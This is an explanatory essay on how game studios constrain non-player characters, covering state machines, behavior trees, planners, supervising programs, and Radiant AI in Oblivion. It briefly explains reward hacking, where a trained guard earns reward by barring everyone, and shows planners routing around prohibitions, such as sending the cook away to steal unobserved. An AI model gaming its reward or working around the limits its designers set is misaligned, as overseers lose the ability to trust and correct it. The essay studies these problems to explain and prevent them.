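# What commercial game AI design practice reveals about controlling emergent agent behavior

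## What do game studios mean by controlling a character?

Most video games contain characters that software controls, such as the merchant in a shop, the guard outside a castle or the opposing army in a strategy game. These are usually called non-player characters, or NPCs. The same kind of software runs bots, which take a human player's place, for instance to fill out a team in an online match. A "game agent" is any actor in a game that software controls, including both NPCs and bots.

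Studios have to keep these agents from spoiling the game, and to do so without writing out everything an agent will do. They write rules or goals, or set up a training procedure, and the agent's behavior comes from how these interact with each other and with the player. Behavior that arises this way, without anyone writing it directly, is called emergent behavior. Players enjoy much of it, but some of it creates an exploit, which is a way for a player or an agent to gain an advantage that the designers did not intend. *Scripting Versus Emergence* (Sweetser and Wiles, 2005) describes how players of the shooter *Deus Ex* attached explosive mines to walls, climbed them like the rungs of a ladder and left the map, which the developers had not foreseen. Designers guard against such problems with guardrails, which here means any limits on what an agent may do or say.

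### What the studio wants from a guard

A programmer could make a guard at a castle gate excellent at his job, so that he never looks away, never misses with the crossbow and calls out the garrison at the first footstep. The player would die at the gate a few times and then quit the game.

The game programmer Dill (2013) wrote in *What is Game AI?* that the purpose of game AI is "enabling the developers to create a compelling experience for the player". Dill contrasts this with the textbook definition of an intelligent agent, which picks the actions that maximize its chances of success. Game characters are better compared to cartoon characters such as Wile E. Coyote, who mostly does the opposite.

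*Pac-Man* shows why the difference matters. In *Expressive AI*, Mateas (2003) considers what would happen if the four ghosts were as good as possible at catching the player. If each ghost chased the player directly, they would trail behind in a line and only the first would matter. If they cooperated to block the corridors of the maze, they would corner the player every time. In an interview that Mateas quotes, the game's designer, Toru Iwatani, says he instead gave the ghosts different ways of moving and made them attack in waves, then scatter and regroup, because a human being under constant attack "becomes discouraged". Those ghosts would have scored poorly as hunters on the usual measures of AI research, time to finish a task and number of errors.

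The first *Warcraft*, a 1994 strategy game from Blizzard, is a blunter case. By Dill's account, the computer opponent waited a fixed time and then created attackers just beyond the player's sight. It stopped creating them when the player's defenses had nearly collapsed, so players of any skill level won a desperate battle. The story is a developers' anecdote, but Dill confirmed it with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on the studio's strategy games. Dill adds that the trick fails once players notice it, because they don't like being patronized.

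An agent that loses too easily does as much damage. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) describes how the critic Tom Chick grew fond of *Empire: Total War* while learning its systems, then lost interest when he found that the computer opponent could not handle them. For example, it could not organize an invasion by sea, so a player who knew this had little reason to defend a coast. Johnson, a designer who worked on the *Civilization* series, separated "good" AI from "fun" AI in a talk described in Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose* and placed *Civilization* awkwardly between the two.

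The guard should usually lose in an interesting way, and the player has to be able to make sense of him. In *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, an account of the AI in the shooter *Halo 2*, Isla (2005) writes that an untrained observer should be able to guess a character's internal state and predict what it will do next. Cleverness can make this harder. Dill points out that a sound decision can look random to a player who doesn't know what the character knows.

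The sources agree that controlling a character means designers can create the experience they intend and correct the character when the experience comes out wrong. Dill calls this "authorial control", and it has little to do with the agent's own score. The sources are people who build or study games, and none of them ran an experiment, but testimony is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what studios want.

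### Seven ways to build him

The oldest common method is the finite state machine, a controller that is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state by written rules. A guard, for example, might watch, fight or flee. He switches from watching to fighting when he sees an intruder, and from fighting to fleeing when he is badly wounded. In 2005 Sweetser and Wiles called finite state machines by far the most popular technique, because they are simple to program and easy to debug.

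A behavior tree is a controller that checks a branching list of behaviors in order and runs the first that applies. Much of the design lies in choosing that order. The guard might flee if badly hurt, otherwise fight any intruder in view, otherwise look into a noise, and otherwise stand at the gate.

A utility system scores every available action and picks the one with the highest score. A guard might score shouting for help at 0.7, fighting at 0.6 and fleeing at 0.4, so he shouts. As his wounds add up, the score for fleeing rises above the others and he flees. State machines and behavior trees typically ask yes-or-no questions, and Dill argues in *Dual-Utility Reasoning* that scores better account for the nuances of a situation.

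With a planner, the designer supplies a goal and a set of actions, and the controller searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The guard's goal is that no intruder remains inside the walls. Shooting requires a loaded crossbow and loading requires bolts, so the planner may send him to the armory first, although nobody wrote a rule sending him there when an intruder comes. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006), a paper on the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, explains that a planning system leaves the character to put the actions in order, whereas a state machine specifies exactly how the character behaves in every situation.

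The next two methods replace written rules with training. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Over many thousands of simulated nights, the guard might gain a point for every minute in which no intruder gets through and lose ten for every intruder who does. He might then learn to bar the gate to everyone, including the lord of the castle. Earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. One remedy is a constraint, which is a limit, separate from the reward, on how often a behavior may occur. For example, the guard may turn away at most one honest visitor a night.

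Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded behavior, usually that of human players. The studio records people playing the guard and trains a model to do what they did in similar situations, so the model also picks up their bad habits.

The newest candidate is a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in reply. In slides for a game programming course, Sheffer and Rhodin sketch the simplest arrangement, in which the game's code describes the situation in words (how far away the visitor is, which weapons the guard has) and asks the model for a one-word answer. If the answer is "sword", ordinary code makes the guard use a sword. The same model could also write the guard's side of a conversation with the visitor, and no writer at the studio would have read those lines beforehand.

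*Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) lists what each method requires: human ingenuity and time for hand-written behavior, a fast simulator of the game for planning move by move, training time for reinforcement learning, and recordings of play for imitation. A planner that works with abstract goals and actions, as in *F.E.A.R.*, doesn't need the simulator. How much of the guard's behavior a person wrote matters more for control. A person writes every change of state for a state machine, the goal and the actions for a planner, and perhaps only the reward for reinforcement learning.

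Dill describes the choice as a tradeoff between authorial control and reactivity, meaning a character's ability to respond to the details of the moment. The two can coexist, but to adjust a reactive character, a developer has to work out how a change will affect its decisions, whereas a scripted character's actions can be changed directly. This indirectness is one reason very few games had used machine learning for their core AI when Dill wrote in 2013. Another is that designers state their aims in words such as "fun" or "cool attitude", which are hard to turn into a formula.

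### Scripting and emergence

Developers face the same choice when designing a whole game, and Sweetser and Wiles describe it most fully. Developers can script the game, which means anticipating particular objects, events and player actions and building each by hand. Or they can define general rules and let play emerge from how the rules combine. Sweetser and Wiles give the example of shooting a window. In a scripted game, the gun's code lists everything the gun can break, so a window missing from the list doesn't break when shot. In an emergent game, glass reacts to the bullet's properties, so any gun breaks any glass.

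A scripted guard at the castle responds to a bribe because a writer thought of bribes. If the game instead has rules that fire spreads to wood and guards run from fire, a player can get in by setting fire to a hay cart beside the gate, even if no one at the studio thought of hay carts.

Sweetser and Wiles compare the two approaches on five points:

| | Scripting | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | Developers set up and test each element by hand | Much planning and tuning at first; afterwards designers drop ready-made objects into a level |
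| Later changes | A fix means visiting every copy of an object | A fix to a type of object reaches every copy |
| Creative control | Full; designers fix the order of events | Reduced; a particular story is harder to tell |
| Uncertainty | None in principle, though inconsistencies still call for extensive testing | The game can behave in ways nobody anticipated, and testers may miss them |
| Guiding the player | Simple, since the developer knows what the player will do | Players need more feedback, because they can try more things |

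The comparison draws largely on talks and articles by working designers, chiefly Harvey Smith and Doug Church. It reports experience and contains no counts of faults or hours. Sweetser and Wiles overstate the control that scripting gives when they write that nothing happens in a scripted game that the developer did not plan. One of their own examples of inconsistency is a player stuck in a dungeon wall, which is an unplanned event. Dill also warns that any change to a character's code may have unintended side effects.

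Both kinds of game produce surprises. In a scripted game, a surprise is usually a mistake, and a programmer can find the faulty line. In an emergent game, a surprise can arise even when every rule works as written. The ladder is possible because mines stick to walls and players can stand on objects, and each rule is fine on its own. This is why emergent games depend so heavily on playtesting, in which people or programs play an unfinished game to find its faults, and why Sweetser and Wiles doubt that playtesting will find everything.

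They recommend a compromise in which the studio hard-codes the boundaries, such as the story and the objectives, and lets interactions and strategies emerge inside them. At least one successful series, *Halo*, already worked in roughly this way. According to *Dude, where's my Warthog?*, slides adapted from a talk by Isla, the designer gives the characters a "playground" in which they may do whatever they want, and steers the battle by moving them from one playground to another.

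Some designers deny that emergence reduces their control. At a New York conference in November 2013, Warren Spector, one of the makers of *Deus Ex*, urged his audience to favor emergent play. He argued, in effect, that a clever puzzle with one solution shows off the designer, when the game should let players show how clever they are. Andrew Plotkin, who writes text adventures, replied in the Zarfhome blog post *Emergent gameplay vs whatever the other kind is* (2013) that complicated systems also express their designer's intent, or designers would not spend so much effort getting them right. The post quotes similar points from two other designers. Michael Brough says emergent interactions belong to the "possibility space the designer set up", and Emily Short observes that a set of rules can itself express a view of the world. Plotkin also objects to placing a whole game on a single scale from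 scripted to emergent. *BioShock* has both open-ended combat and a fixed sequence of story chapters, so it is more useful to ask which of its interactions are emergent.

Plotkin is right that the designer remains present in the rules, but that does not mean the designer controls the results. The makers of *Deus Ex* intended a world in which players would improvise, and players did, but they also found an unintended route off the map. Plotkin concedes much of this in the comments under the post, writing that when a system has many unobvious consequences, it "becomes impossible for the designer to balance them". The designer's intent sets the range of things that can happen, but someone still has to check what that range includes.

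### The world around the guard

A studio that dislikes what a character does can also change the game world instead of the character. Computer opponents in strategy games had long had trouble getting troops, transport ships and escorts to the same beach at the same time. Johnson reports that the designer Brian Reynolds removed transport ships from *Rise of Nations*. Instead, soldiers who reach the shore turn into boats, cross the water and turn back into soldiers. The AI did not have to get any better at invasions, and quite a few players were glad not to have to manage transport ships.

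The studio also has complete information about its game world and can give its characters as much of it as it likes. Dill's *Kohan 2* occasionally cheated by sending the computer player to explore a spot where the game's data already showed something worth finding. No reviewer noticed the cheating, and several praised its side effects as intelligence. The studio can also correct faults after release with a hotfix, a small correction to a game that is already running.

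The developer of a general agent has few of these powers. A general agent is an AI system that carries out open-ended tasks in the real world, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. No single designer controls the websites it visits or the people it writes to, and if the agent handles some part of the world badly, its developer cannot remove that part.

Authorial control and alignment also differ in what counts as success, though a high score doesn't prove it in either case. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The goal of game AI, as Dill defines it, is to appear intelligent and to have an effect on the player, so a guard in a game only has to look loyal. But an agent with access to someone's bank account has to do what its user intends even when nobody is watching.

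Game studios have had decades of practice with characters that act on their own, and some of their methods may carry over to general agents. An ordered list of priorities can govern an agent in any setting, but turning soldiers into boats is possible only because the studio sets the rules of the world. Most practices fall between these two, and the question for each is how much of its success comes from the method itself and how much from the studio's control over the game world.

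## How do designers limit what a hand-written character can do?

Designers limit each of the four hand-written controllers in a different way. They list the permitted transitions in a finite state machine, order the branches of a behavior tree, shape the curves that produce a utility system's scores, and set the preconditions and costs of a planner's actions. When these limits don't suffice, the studio adds others outside the controller, for example by confining the character to one part of the map or by having another program decide when he may attack.

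These limits are documented in two finished shooters, whose AI programmers wrote about their work in detail. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes the behavior tree Bungie used for *Halo 2*, and several papers by Orkin describe the planner behind *F.E.A.R.*, which Monolith released in 2005. Both programmers are reliable sources on how their own code worked, but they measured little, so their judgments of how well it worked are professional opinion.

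### Permitted transitions

A guard controlled by a state machine can move from one state to another only if a programmer has written a rule for it. If no rule leads from watching to sleeping, he can't fall asleep while on watch. A designer can confirm this by reading the list of rules, which is a simpler check than any of the other controllers allows.

The list of transitions grows quickly, though. A machine with 3 states has at most 6, but one with 20 states has up to 380, and a designer has to decide whether each should exist and when it should happen. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *Beyond Compartmentalized Actions*, gives the example of a character who answers a telephone. At first he only has to pick up, say hello, and either talk or call his sister. Then the developers add caller ID, call waiting and a rule for what to say if the building is on fire. Once the same machine also covers eating,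 working and driving, in all their combinations, any change risks producing unexpected results.

In Monolith's 2002 spy game *No One Lives Forever 2*, characters typically had about 25 goals, such as sleeping, patrolling or chasing, and each goal contained its own small state machine. Orkin recounts in *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* that seemingly simple requests caused problems. When the designers wanted characters to turn on the lights in dark rooms, the programmers had to go back to the code of every goal.

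Splitting up the machine also caused a new kind of fault. Only the goal for working recorded that a character was sitting at a desk, and each goal had to return him to a neutral position before another could begin. If the player shot him at the desk, he finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor. Orkin wanted him to slump over the desk. Strict limits on transitions had not made the behavior sensible, because a programmer had permitted every step in the sequence.

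### The order of the branches

A behavior tree removes most transitions between behaviors, because the controller runs the first behavior on its list whose condition holds. In *Halo 2*, a behavior higher on the list could interrupt a lower one at any moment. Isla writes that a behavior's place in the tree matters as much to the decision as its condition does.

Sometimes the right order depends on the situation. A character in *Halo 2* should normally fight rather than climb into a nearby vehicle, but if the player is sitting in the vehicle, he should get in. The solution was an "impulse", a small entry in the list that refers to a behavior listed elsewhere. The order then becomes:

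1. If the player is in a vehicle, get in.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a vehicle.

Sudden events go through the same list. When a leader dies, his followers may run away. Isla had the death add a flee impulse to the tree for a second or two, rather than using the simplest code, which would force them to run at once. Behaviors with a higher priority still came first, so a character who was already getting into the player's vehicle would not turn around and run.

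Designers could also lock parts of the tree. A passenger in a vehicle could not use the branches for fleeing or searching. For one stage of a battle, a designer could give a group of characters a "style", a list of allowed and forbidden behaviors. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, an aggressive style ruled out self-preservation, and a noncombatant style allowed only idling and retreat.

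Isla calls styles "a very powerful and very dangerous tool". A designer who forbade too many behaviors could leave a character with nothing to do, or with so few options that its behavior looked random. Bungie's designers therefore usually picked a style from a small library instead of writing one for a particular battle. Both the lead designer and the AI programmer had approved every style in the library.

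Much of the work was setting numbers. A behavior usually had three to five adjustable settings. With about 115 behaviors and 30 types of character, even three settings each came to 10,350 numbers, and nobody could tell which of them was making a particular enemy feel wrong. Bungie addressed this by letting one character inherit settings from another. A white elite is a tougher and more aggressive version of a red elite, so its file needed only the settings for fighting and toughness, and the program took the rest from the red elite. This saves work but somewhat reduces variety, since two types differ only where someone has given them different settings.

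### Score curves

In a utility system, a character takes the action with the highest score, and designers limit its behavior by choosing the curves that turn facts about the situation into scores. Suppose a guard's score for fighting is always 0.6, and his score for fleeing is the fraction of his health he has lost. He flees once he has lost 60% of his health. Squaring that fraction lowers the score for fleeing, so he keeps fighting until he has lost about 77%.

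Curves are good for adjusting when a character switches actions, but poor for ensuring that it never takes a particular action. An action with a low score is still chosen if every other action scores lower. Each new action's curve has to be right relative to all the others in every situation that might come up.

Isla considered using scores in *Halo 2* but decided against them for the main decisions. Adjusting numbers to get a specific set of priorities was feasible with two or three choices but "almost impossible" with twenty or more, and the rule about the player's vehicle is the sort of priority that is hard to express this way. Scores also cause dithering, in which the character flips back and forth between two actions with nearly equal scores. The usual remedy is to add a bonus to the score of whatever the character is already doing.

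Dill prefers scores because they account for the nuances of a situation, but Dill's dual-utility reasoning doesn't rely on scores alone. It gives each option a rank and a weight, discards options whose weight is zero, and uses the weights to choose only among the remaining options of the highest rank. The ranks act as an ordered list, and a weight of zero prohibits an option. So both programmers wanted firm priorities for the important decisions, and they disagree mainly about how much to leave to scores after that.

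### Preconditions and costs

*F.E.A.R.* has a state machine too, but with only three states. A character is going somewhere, playing an animation, or using an object, which is a special case of playing an animation. Orkin argues that characters never do anything else. Taking cover, for example, means moving to a position and playing a ducking animation. The planner handles the hard part, which is deciding when to move and what to play.

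Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the character can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For the guard, having a loaded crossbow was a precondition for shooting. The planner starts from the goal, such as the target being dead, and looks for actions with that effect. It then looks for actions that satisfy their preconditions, and repeats this until it reaches the present situation. It searches using A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that most games use to find a short route across a map. Here the steps of the route are actions, and the developers set a cost for each.

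Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* describes a soldier who can kill his target with a plain attack or go to a covered position and fire from there. If each action costs 1, the plain attack costs 1 and the covered attack costs 2, so he stands in the open and shoots. Monolith wanted soldiers who looked intelligent, so it raised the cost of the plain attack to 5.

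A* always extends the plan with the lowest total of cost so far plus estimated remaining cost, which in *F.E.A.R.* is the number of unmet conditions. The plain attack has a total of 5 (5 + 0). Firing from cover has a total of 2 (1 + 1), since the soldier isn't in cover yet. The planner therefore extends the second plan by adding the walk to cover, which completes it with a total of 2 (2 + 0). If there is no cover to go to, the plain attack is still available at 5.

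Preconditions and missing actions work differently, as Orkin demonstrates with three characters who share the goals of patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier patrols the warehouse and shoots when he sees the player. The assassin moves about under a cloak that hides him, clings to a wall, then jumps down and attacks with his fists. The rat patrols but never attacks, because none of its actions can achieve the goal of killing the player. The planner finds no plan for that goal, so the rat goes back to patrolling.

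The planner saved labor that *No One Lives Forever 2* had wasted. A programmer could now make characters turn on the lights by adding one action and one precondition, which would apply to every plan that involves walking into a room. Late in development, the team created a flying drone by combining the ghost's actions for moving through the air with the soldier's actions for shooting. The saved labor mattered because the studio had only one AI programmer. However, fixed sequences became harder to enforce. To make a character always draw his weapon before running at the target, designers had to tighten the preconditions, which made the actions less useful elsewhere.

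Characters close to a grenade were supposed to run away or flinch, but the team was surprised to find that characters farther off turned their heads to watch it land. Preconditions ruled out running and flinching at that distance, so the planner chose the next action with the same effect. That action was looking toward a disturbance, which the team had written for reacting to noises. Orkin was pleased with the result, but the same mechanism could just as well produce unwanted behavior, because a planner will use any permitted action that has the right effect, regardless of what the action's author intended.

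Larger patterns arose in the same way. Orkin says the game had no code for flanking, though players saw squads flank them. A program that coordinated the squad ordered a soldier to new cover, and his route around a wall brought him out at the player's side. The soldiers could also put their own goals ahead of orders, for example by running from a grenade.

Monolith kept using planners, including in *Shadow of Mordor* (2014). Crystal Dynamics, which used one in its *Tomb Raider* games, had to debug behaviors that were "often novel or unexpected", according to the description of a later conference session, GDC Vault's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*. So planners reduce the work of writing behaviors, but extra testing offsets part of that saving.

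Wardrip-Fruin gives a reason why so much freedom did little harm in *F.E.A.R.* The game is a microworld, a small, simplified place built by its designers, and planners had long been known to cope badly with anything more complicated. Plans are short, and if one fails, the planner makes a new one. The characters also have little time to make many mistakes, since an enemy lives for about 12 seconds, according to Orkin's conference slides.

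### The hungry guard

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the designer uses a cost or a precondition. The guard at the castle gate is hungry, and his goal is to have eaten. He has three actions:

- He can work, which costs 4 and gives him money.
- He can buy food, which costs 3 and requires money.
- He can steal food, which costs 1 and requires nothing.

The planner picks the plan with the lowest total weight that ends the character's hunger. If he has money, he can buy food, which has a weight of 3, or steal it, which has a weight of 1, so he steals. If he has no money, the honest plan is to work and then buy food, which has a total weight of 7, so he still steals.

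To stop the gate guard from stealing food, the designer raises the cost of stealing to 5. A guard with money now buys his food, because 3 is less than 5. But a guard without money still steals, because 5 is less than 7. If the designer tests the game on payday, when guards have money, the problem will seem solved.

If stealing had a cost of 8, the penniless guard would go to work instead. But if there is no work at night, stealing is the only plan that reaches the goal, and the planner will choose it even at a cost of 8,000.

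| Rule for stealing | Guard with money | Guard without money | Guard without money, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 | Steals (1) | Steals (1) | Steals (1) |
| Cost 5 | Buys (3) | Steals (5) | Steals (5) |
| Cost 8 | Buys (3) | Works and buys (7) | Steals (8) |
| Action removed | Buys (3) | Works and buys (7) | Stays hungry |

Designers can discourage an action by giving it a high cost, or forbid it with a precondition. A cost only has an effect in comparison with the alternatives, so the designer has to know what all the alternatives will be. If the designer removes the stealing action, or adds a precondition that the guard can't meet, the guard won't steal however hungry he gets. But then he has no way to deal with hunger at night, and he can't steal in situations where the designer might want him to, such as a siege. A narrower precondition, which permits stealing only when the castle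 is under siege, would solve the second problem.

A precondition may not work as a prohibition, because a planner looks for actions that make preconditions true. Suppose the designer writes that the guard may steal only if nobody is watching the pantry. If the guard also has an action for sending the cook on an errand, the plan may be to send the cook away and then steal. Orkin had a second type, the "context precondition," which the program checks but never tries to satisfy, so prohibitions belong there.

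Prohibiting one action also leaves the others available. If the guard has a general action for picking up objects, and a loaf of bread is an object, he can still take the bread from the pantry. The characters in *F.E.A.R.* came to watch grenades in the same way. To be sure that the guard never takes food, the designer has to find every action that could let him take it.

Stories about the characters in *Oblivion*, a role-playing game from 2006, turn on the same difference, and penalties in reinforcement learning work like costs.

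### Limits outside the character

A designer who can't get the right behavior from the controller can switch it off for a while with a scripted override. For example, when the king arrives at the castle, a script walks the guard to the gate and makes him kneel, even if he is hungry. In *F.E.A.R.*, designers scripted individual characters only for story elements and left the fighting to the planner. As with scripting a whole game, the designer gains control but has to do more work. The scene also looks the same every time, and the designer has to plan for obstacles, such as a cart the player has parked where the guard is supposed to kneel.

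Designers can also limit where a character can go. The designers of *Halo 2* placed "firing positions" around a level, and a character chose among these points when it needed a place to shoot or hide. An "order" made one group of points available to a squad, and a trigger could switch the squad to another order, for instance after a certain number of its members had died. This let the designer move the battle from a hillside back to a bunker without telling any individual where to stand. An order could also forbid vehicles or make the squad hold its fire until someone shot at it.

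This takes less work than scripting, and Isla rejected having designers specify everything a character does because it was too complex. But someone still has to place the points and write the orders for every battle. For the larger battles of *Halo 3*, Bungie had designers list tasks in order of importance, such as guarding a door and, if possible, also the hallway. The program then decided who did what. Confinement makes behavior somewhat less varied, since a character will not chase the player past the last point, and an observant player can exploit this.

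Some games also keep certain characters alive no matter what they or anyone else does. In Bethesda's *Skyrim* (2011), designers can mark a character as essential. An essential character who runs out of health drops to their knees and gets up again later, so neither a dragon nor the player can kill someone needed later in the story. Bethesda's earlier *Morrowind* (2002) let such characters die, then told the player that the prophecy was broken and offered a choice between loading a saved game and continuing in a doomed world. Protection takes only one setting per character and works against causes of death that designers didn't anticipate. However, the player can no longer change the story by killing a protected character, and it looks odd when a shopkeeper repeatedly survives attacks that should be fatal.

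The most elaborate outside limit is a supervising program, which controls the pace of the game while the characters control their own movements. The simplest version is a timer. On the first level of *Pac-Man*, the ghosts scatter for 7 seconds and chase the player for 20, then repeat the cycle once. They then scatter for 5 seconds, chase for 20, scatter for another 5, and chase indefinitely.

*Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 Valve game in which four players fight through hordes of infected people, adjusts its pace to the players. Its "AI Director" estimates how intense the experience is for each player. The estimate rises when the infected injure the player or die nearby, and falls when things are quiet. Michael Booth, who developed the system, explained in a 2009 conference talk that the Director creates enemies until the intensity peaks, and continues for a few more seconds. It then holds most of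 them back until the intensity has fallen, and gives the players 30 to 45 seconds of rest. The infected can stay simple because the Director controls how many there are and when they come.

In *Alien: Isolation* (2014), by Creative Assembly, the supervising program manages a single enemy, an alien that hunts the player through a space station. The game's developers have said that the supervisor always has the player's position but gives the alien only a general area to search, so the alien's own controller has to find the player by sight and sound. The supervisor also tracks how much pressure the alien is putting on the player. When the pressure gets too high, it sends the alien away for a while, often into the ventilation ducts.

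A supervisor makes each run through a level a little different. Designers spend less time placing enemies by hand and more time adjusting thresholds, and they can't tell from the level alone what a given player will meet there. The supervisor can choose when and where a character has the chance to behave badly, but it can't improve the character's behavior.

### Grand Theft Auto VI

The simplest way to limit a character is to give it almost nothing to do. Berkay Dursun, an AI programmer who worked on the crowds in the 2026 game *007: First Light*, says that most games fill their streets with figures that have no AI and only repeat animations, according to GTA BOOM's *IO Interactive dev explains why GTA 6 crowds are years ahead*. Dursun considers the crowds in *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which Rockstar Games released in November 2026, at least ten years ahead of the industry.

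Rockstar had earlier tried a more ambitious design for *Grand Theft Auto IV* (2008). The producer, Leslie Benzies, wanted every inhabitant of the city to have a life of their own. The former Rockstar developer Obbe Vermeij recalls in GTA BOOM's *GTA 4 almost gave every NPC a home and a job* that the team worked on this for a while but gave up because it turned into a mess. Vermeij didn't think it mattered, since players accept pedestrians without such lives if the city feels alive. This is one developer's memory, reported by a fan site, but it fits what Orkin and Isla say about complexity.

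For the new game, Rockstar gave pedestrians more freedom to react, within a range that people designed. GamesRadar+'s *600,000 animations are the appetizer*, citing an interview in the magazine *Edge*, reports that designers assign traits such as temperament and aggression, which combine with the player's conduct to determine what a pedestrian does. Rob Nelson, who helps run the studio Rockstar North, says the team asked itself questions such as "How many people are going to go for a weapon?" The limit he describes applies to the whole population, so individual pedestrians don't have to be predictable as long as the right share of them is aggressive.

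The reactions vary widely. A pedestrian who sees the player carrying a shotgun down the street may call the police, according to The Star's *The grand ambitions of 'Grand Theft Auto VI'* (2026), and Insider Gaming (2026) lists cowering, fighting and escalating among the possible responses. *Rob Nelson Reveals New GTA VI Details* (Фазлієва, 2026) notes that a heavy police officer may have to stop and catch his breath during a chase. Policemen in *No One Lives Forever 2* did the same, so the programmers had to add a branch for them to the state machine that all characters used for chasing.

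Rockstar made about 600,000 animations for these characters, compared with 55,000 in *Grand Theft Auto V*. According to TechRadar's *Rockstar reveals it built a GTA 6 team*, Aaron Garbut, the other head of Rockstar North, says that a new team art-directed each character individually, and another team of writers worked only on what pedestrians say. If Orkin is right that characters only move around and play animations, the stock of animations limits what they can do, and a studio that wants more variety without giving up control has to make more animations.

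In 2014 or 2015, a Rockstar animator built a prototype for *Red Dead Redemption 2* in which the player could greet or antagonize any character. Phil Hooker, a technical lead, at first didn't want Nelson to see it, because Nelson was likely to want it everywhere in the game, which would take a lot of work. Nelson did see it and was delighted, and it did turn out to take a lot of work. GamesRadar+'s *A fundamental Red Dead Redemption 2 system provided the basis* tells the story third-hand, by way of the reporter Jason Schreier.

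Nelson also limits realism on purpose. In TROISCOULEURS's *We saw « GTAVI » running at Rockstar North*, he explains that "the goal is not to be realistic, it's to feel realistic", and that this should not slow the game down unnecessarily. He and the journalist Dean Takahashi discussed traffic as an example in *Rockstar's Rob Nelson explains how GTAVI became a living world* (2026). Cars in the game queue at red lights as they do in real life, and if an impatient player hits one, its driver may come after them in a rage. Takahashi describes the studio as struggling to decide how far to take this before the world becomes as boring as a real traffic jam.

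Most of these accounts come from interviews that promoted the game. They are good evidence of what Rockstar intended and how much work it did, but they contain little about which controllers it used. They do show that a game with so much handwork can still include behavior that nobody scripted as a whole. In a demonstration for *Edge*, a man who disliked being stared at quarreled with the player's character and then let his dog off the leash. The dog gave chase, scattered some pigeons, lost interest and went back to its owner. Antipov, in *NPC в GTA VI и будущее игрового ИИ*, attributes this to several separate systems interacting by chance, which is plausible, though Rockstar chose what to demonstrate.

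## What happens when characters are left to choose their own means?

In 2004, Bethesda Softworks presented *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a role-playing game whose characters would receive goals and find their own ways to reach them. It came out in 2006 with about 1,000 characters, run by a system Bethesda called Radiant AI. The game became the best-known case of characters getting out of control. The usual story is that they were so clever that they ruined the game's quests, the missions that make up its plot, until Bethesda restricted them. GameStar's *The Elder Scrolls* (2026) repeated this story in July 2026.

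Bethesda did restrain the characters, partly to protect quests, but the characters weren't clever. Simple rules and badly set numbers explain the incidents that players can still observe, and some of the most famous incidents probably didn't happen the way people tell them.

### The peasant who wants food

Game Informer's *The Elder Scrolls IV Oblivion* (2004), an early preview, gives the example of a peasant who wants food. If he has money, he will probably buy food. If he is broke, he may hunt in the forest, though the guards may come after him for poaching. Or he may steal food, possibly from the player.

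Bethesda wanted this because of the number of characters. Without a script, characters in its previous game, *Morrowind*, did little more than stand about or walk a fixed route. In UESPWiki's *Oblivion Fan Interview*, from before *Oblivion*'s release, executive producer Todd Howard gives the example of Fargoth, a character who needed heavy scripting to sneak around, steal a ring and hide it in a tree stump. Howard wanted that kind of thing to happen with no script. In a statement quoted in The Escapist's *Oblivion NPCs Brought Their World to Life*, he explains that a designer would only have to supply the goal, so the whole population could behave in ways that other studios scripted one character at a time.

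The peasant sounds like a character run by a planner, but the finished game works differently.

### Packages and the number 30

Each character in *Oblivion* has a list of "packages", each an instruction to do one kind of thing, such as eating, sleeping or traveling, at a certain time and place. The game goes down the list and runs the first package whose time and conditions fit, much as a behavior tree does. A character therefore eats at noon because his eating package starts then, not because he is hungry.

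Suppose a baker has a package for eating lunch at the inn but isn't carrying any food, and the loaf on the table belongs to someone else. Whether he takes it depends on his "responsibility", a number from 0 to 100 that designers set for each character. According to UESPWiki's *Responsibility*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, only characters with a responsibility of 30 or less steal what they need to complete a package.

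He has little other freedom in choosing his means. Unlike a planner, the game doesn't search for sequences of actions, so it never compares stealing with working for an hour and then buying bread. This makes the characters easier to control than the preview suggests. A designer can tell from one number whether a character might steal, without knowing what alternatives he will have that day.

The consequences of the theft are harder to foresee. In PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs*, Bacon_, who makes popular videos of the game, explains some of them. In one, a low-ranking guild member named Ohtimbar complains to an innkeeper about harsh fines, crouches, creeps over to a table, steals some food and eats it while the conversation continues. His responsibility is 0, which Bacon_ thinks is a mistake. Theft puts a price on his head. Since characters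 can't go to jail, he has to pay or resist arrest, and if he doesn't have enough gold, the guards may kill him, though nobody at Bethesda wrote a rule that characters should die for stealing food.

Fights depend on other numbers. Every character has a level of aggression and a "disposition" toward each other character, which is roughly how much he likes them. Characters in the same "faction", such as a guild or a family, like each other more. A man named Rimalus Bruiant has an aggression of 50, against 5 for his wife, and someone at Bethesda forgot to add him to the family's faction, so he attacks the family dog with a hammer. Another character, Ontus Vanin, dislikes members of the Mages Guild, especially those of high rank, so he will probably attack the player in the street if the player becomes head of the guild.

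There is good evidence for these cases, since the characters are in the finished game and players can look up their numbers in the editing program that Bethesda released. The PC Gamer journalist also saw a vineyard worker named Shameer, whose responsibility is exactly 30, steal a colleague's lunch. Other effects of the number are less certain. The encyclopedia describes characters with low responsibility as never reporting a crime, but notes that some users got a different result when they attacked a test character whose responsibility was 0.

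### Which stories are true?

Most of the famous incidents date from before the release, so nobody outside Bethesda can observe them. *What was Radiant AI, anyway?*, a 2025 investigation, examined them one by one, and its conclusions differ a good deal from story to story.

| Story | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Addicts kill a drug dealer to get his supply | A Bethesda designer told it, but the finished game can't produce it | Possible only in an earlier version |
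| A hungry guard goes hunting, the other guards follow, and the townspeople go stealing | No source at Bethesda | Very likely invented |
| A minotaur attacks the unicorn it is supposed to protect | A setting in the finished game prevents exactly this | Almost certainly real |
| A character picks up a magic staff that a tester dropped, and uses it on the tester | The finished game still allows it | Real |

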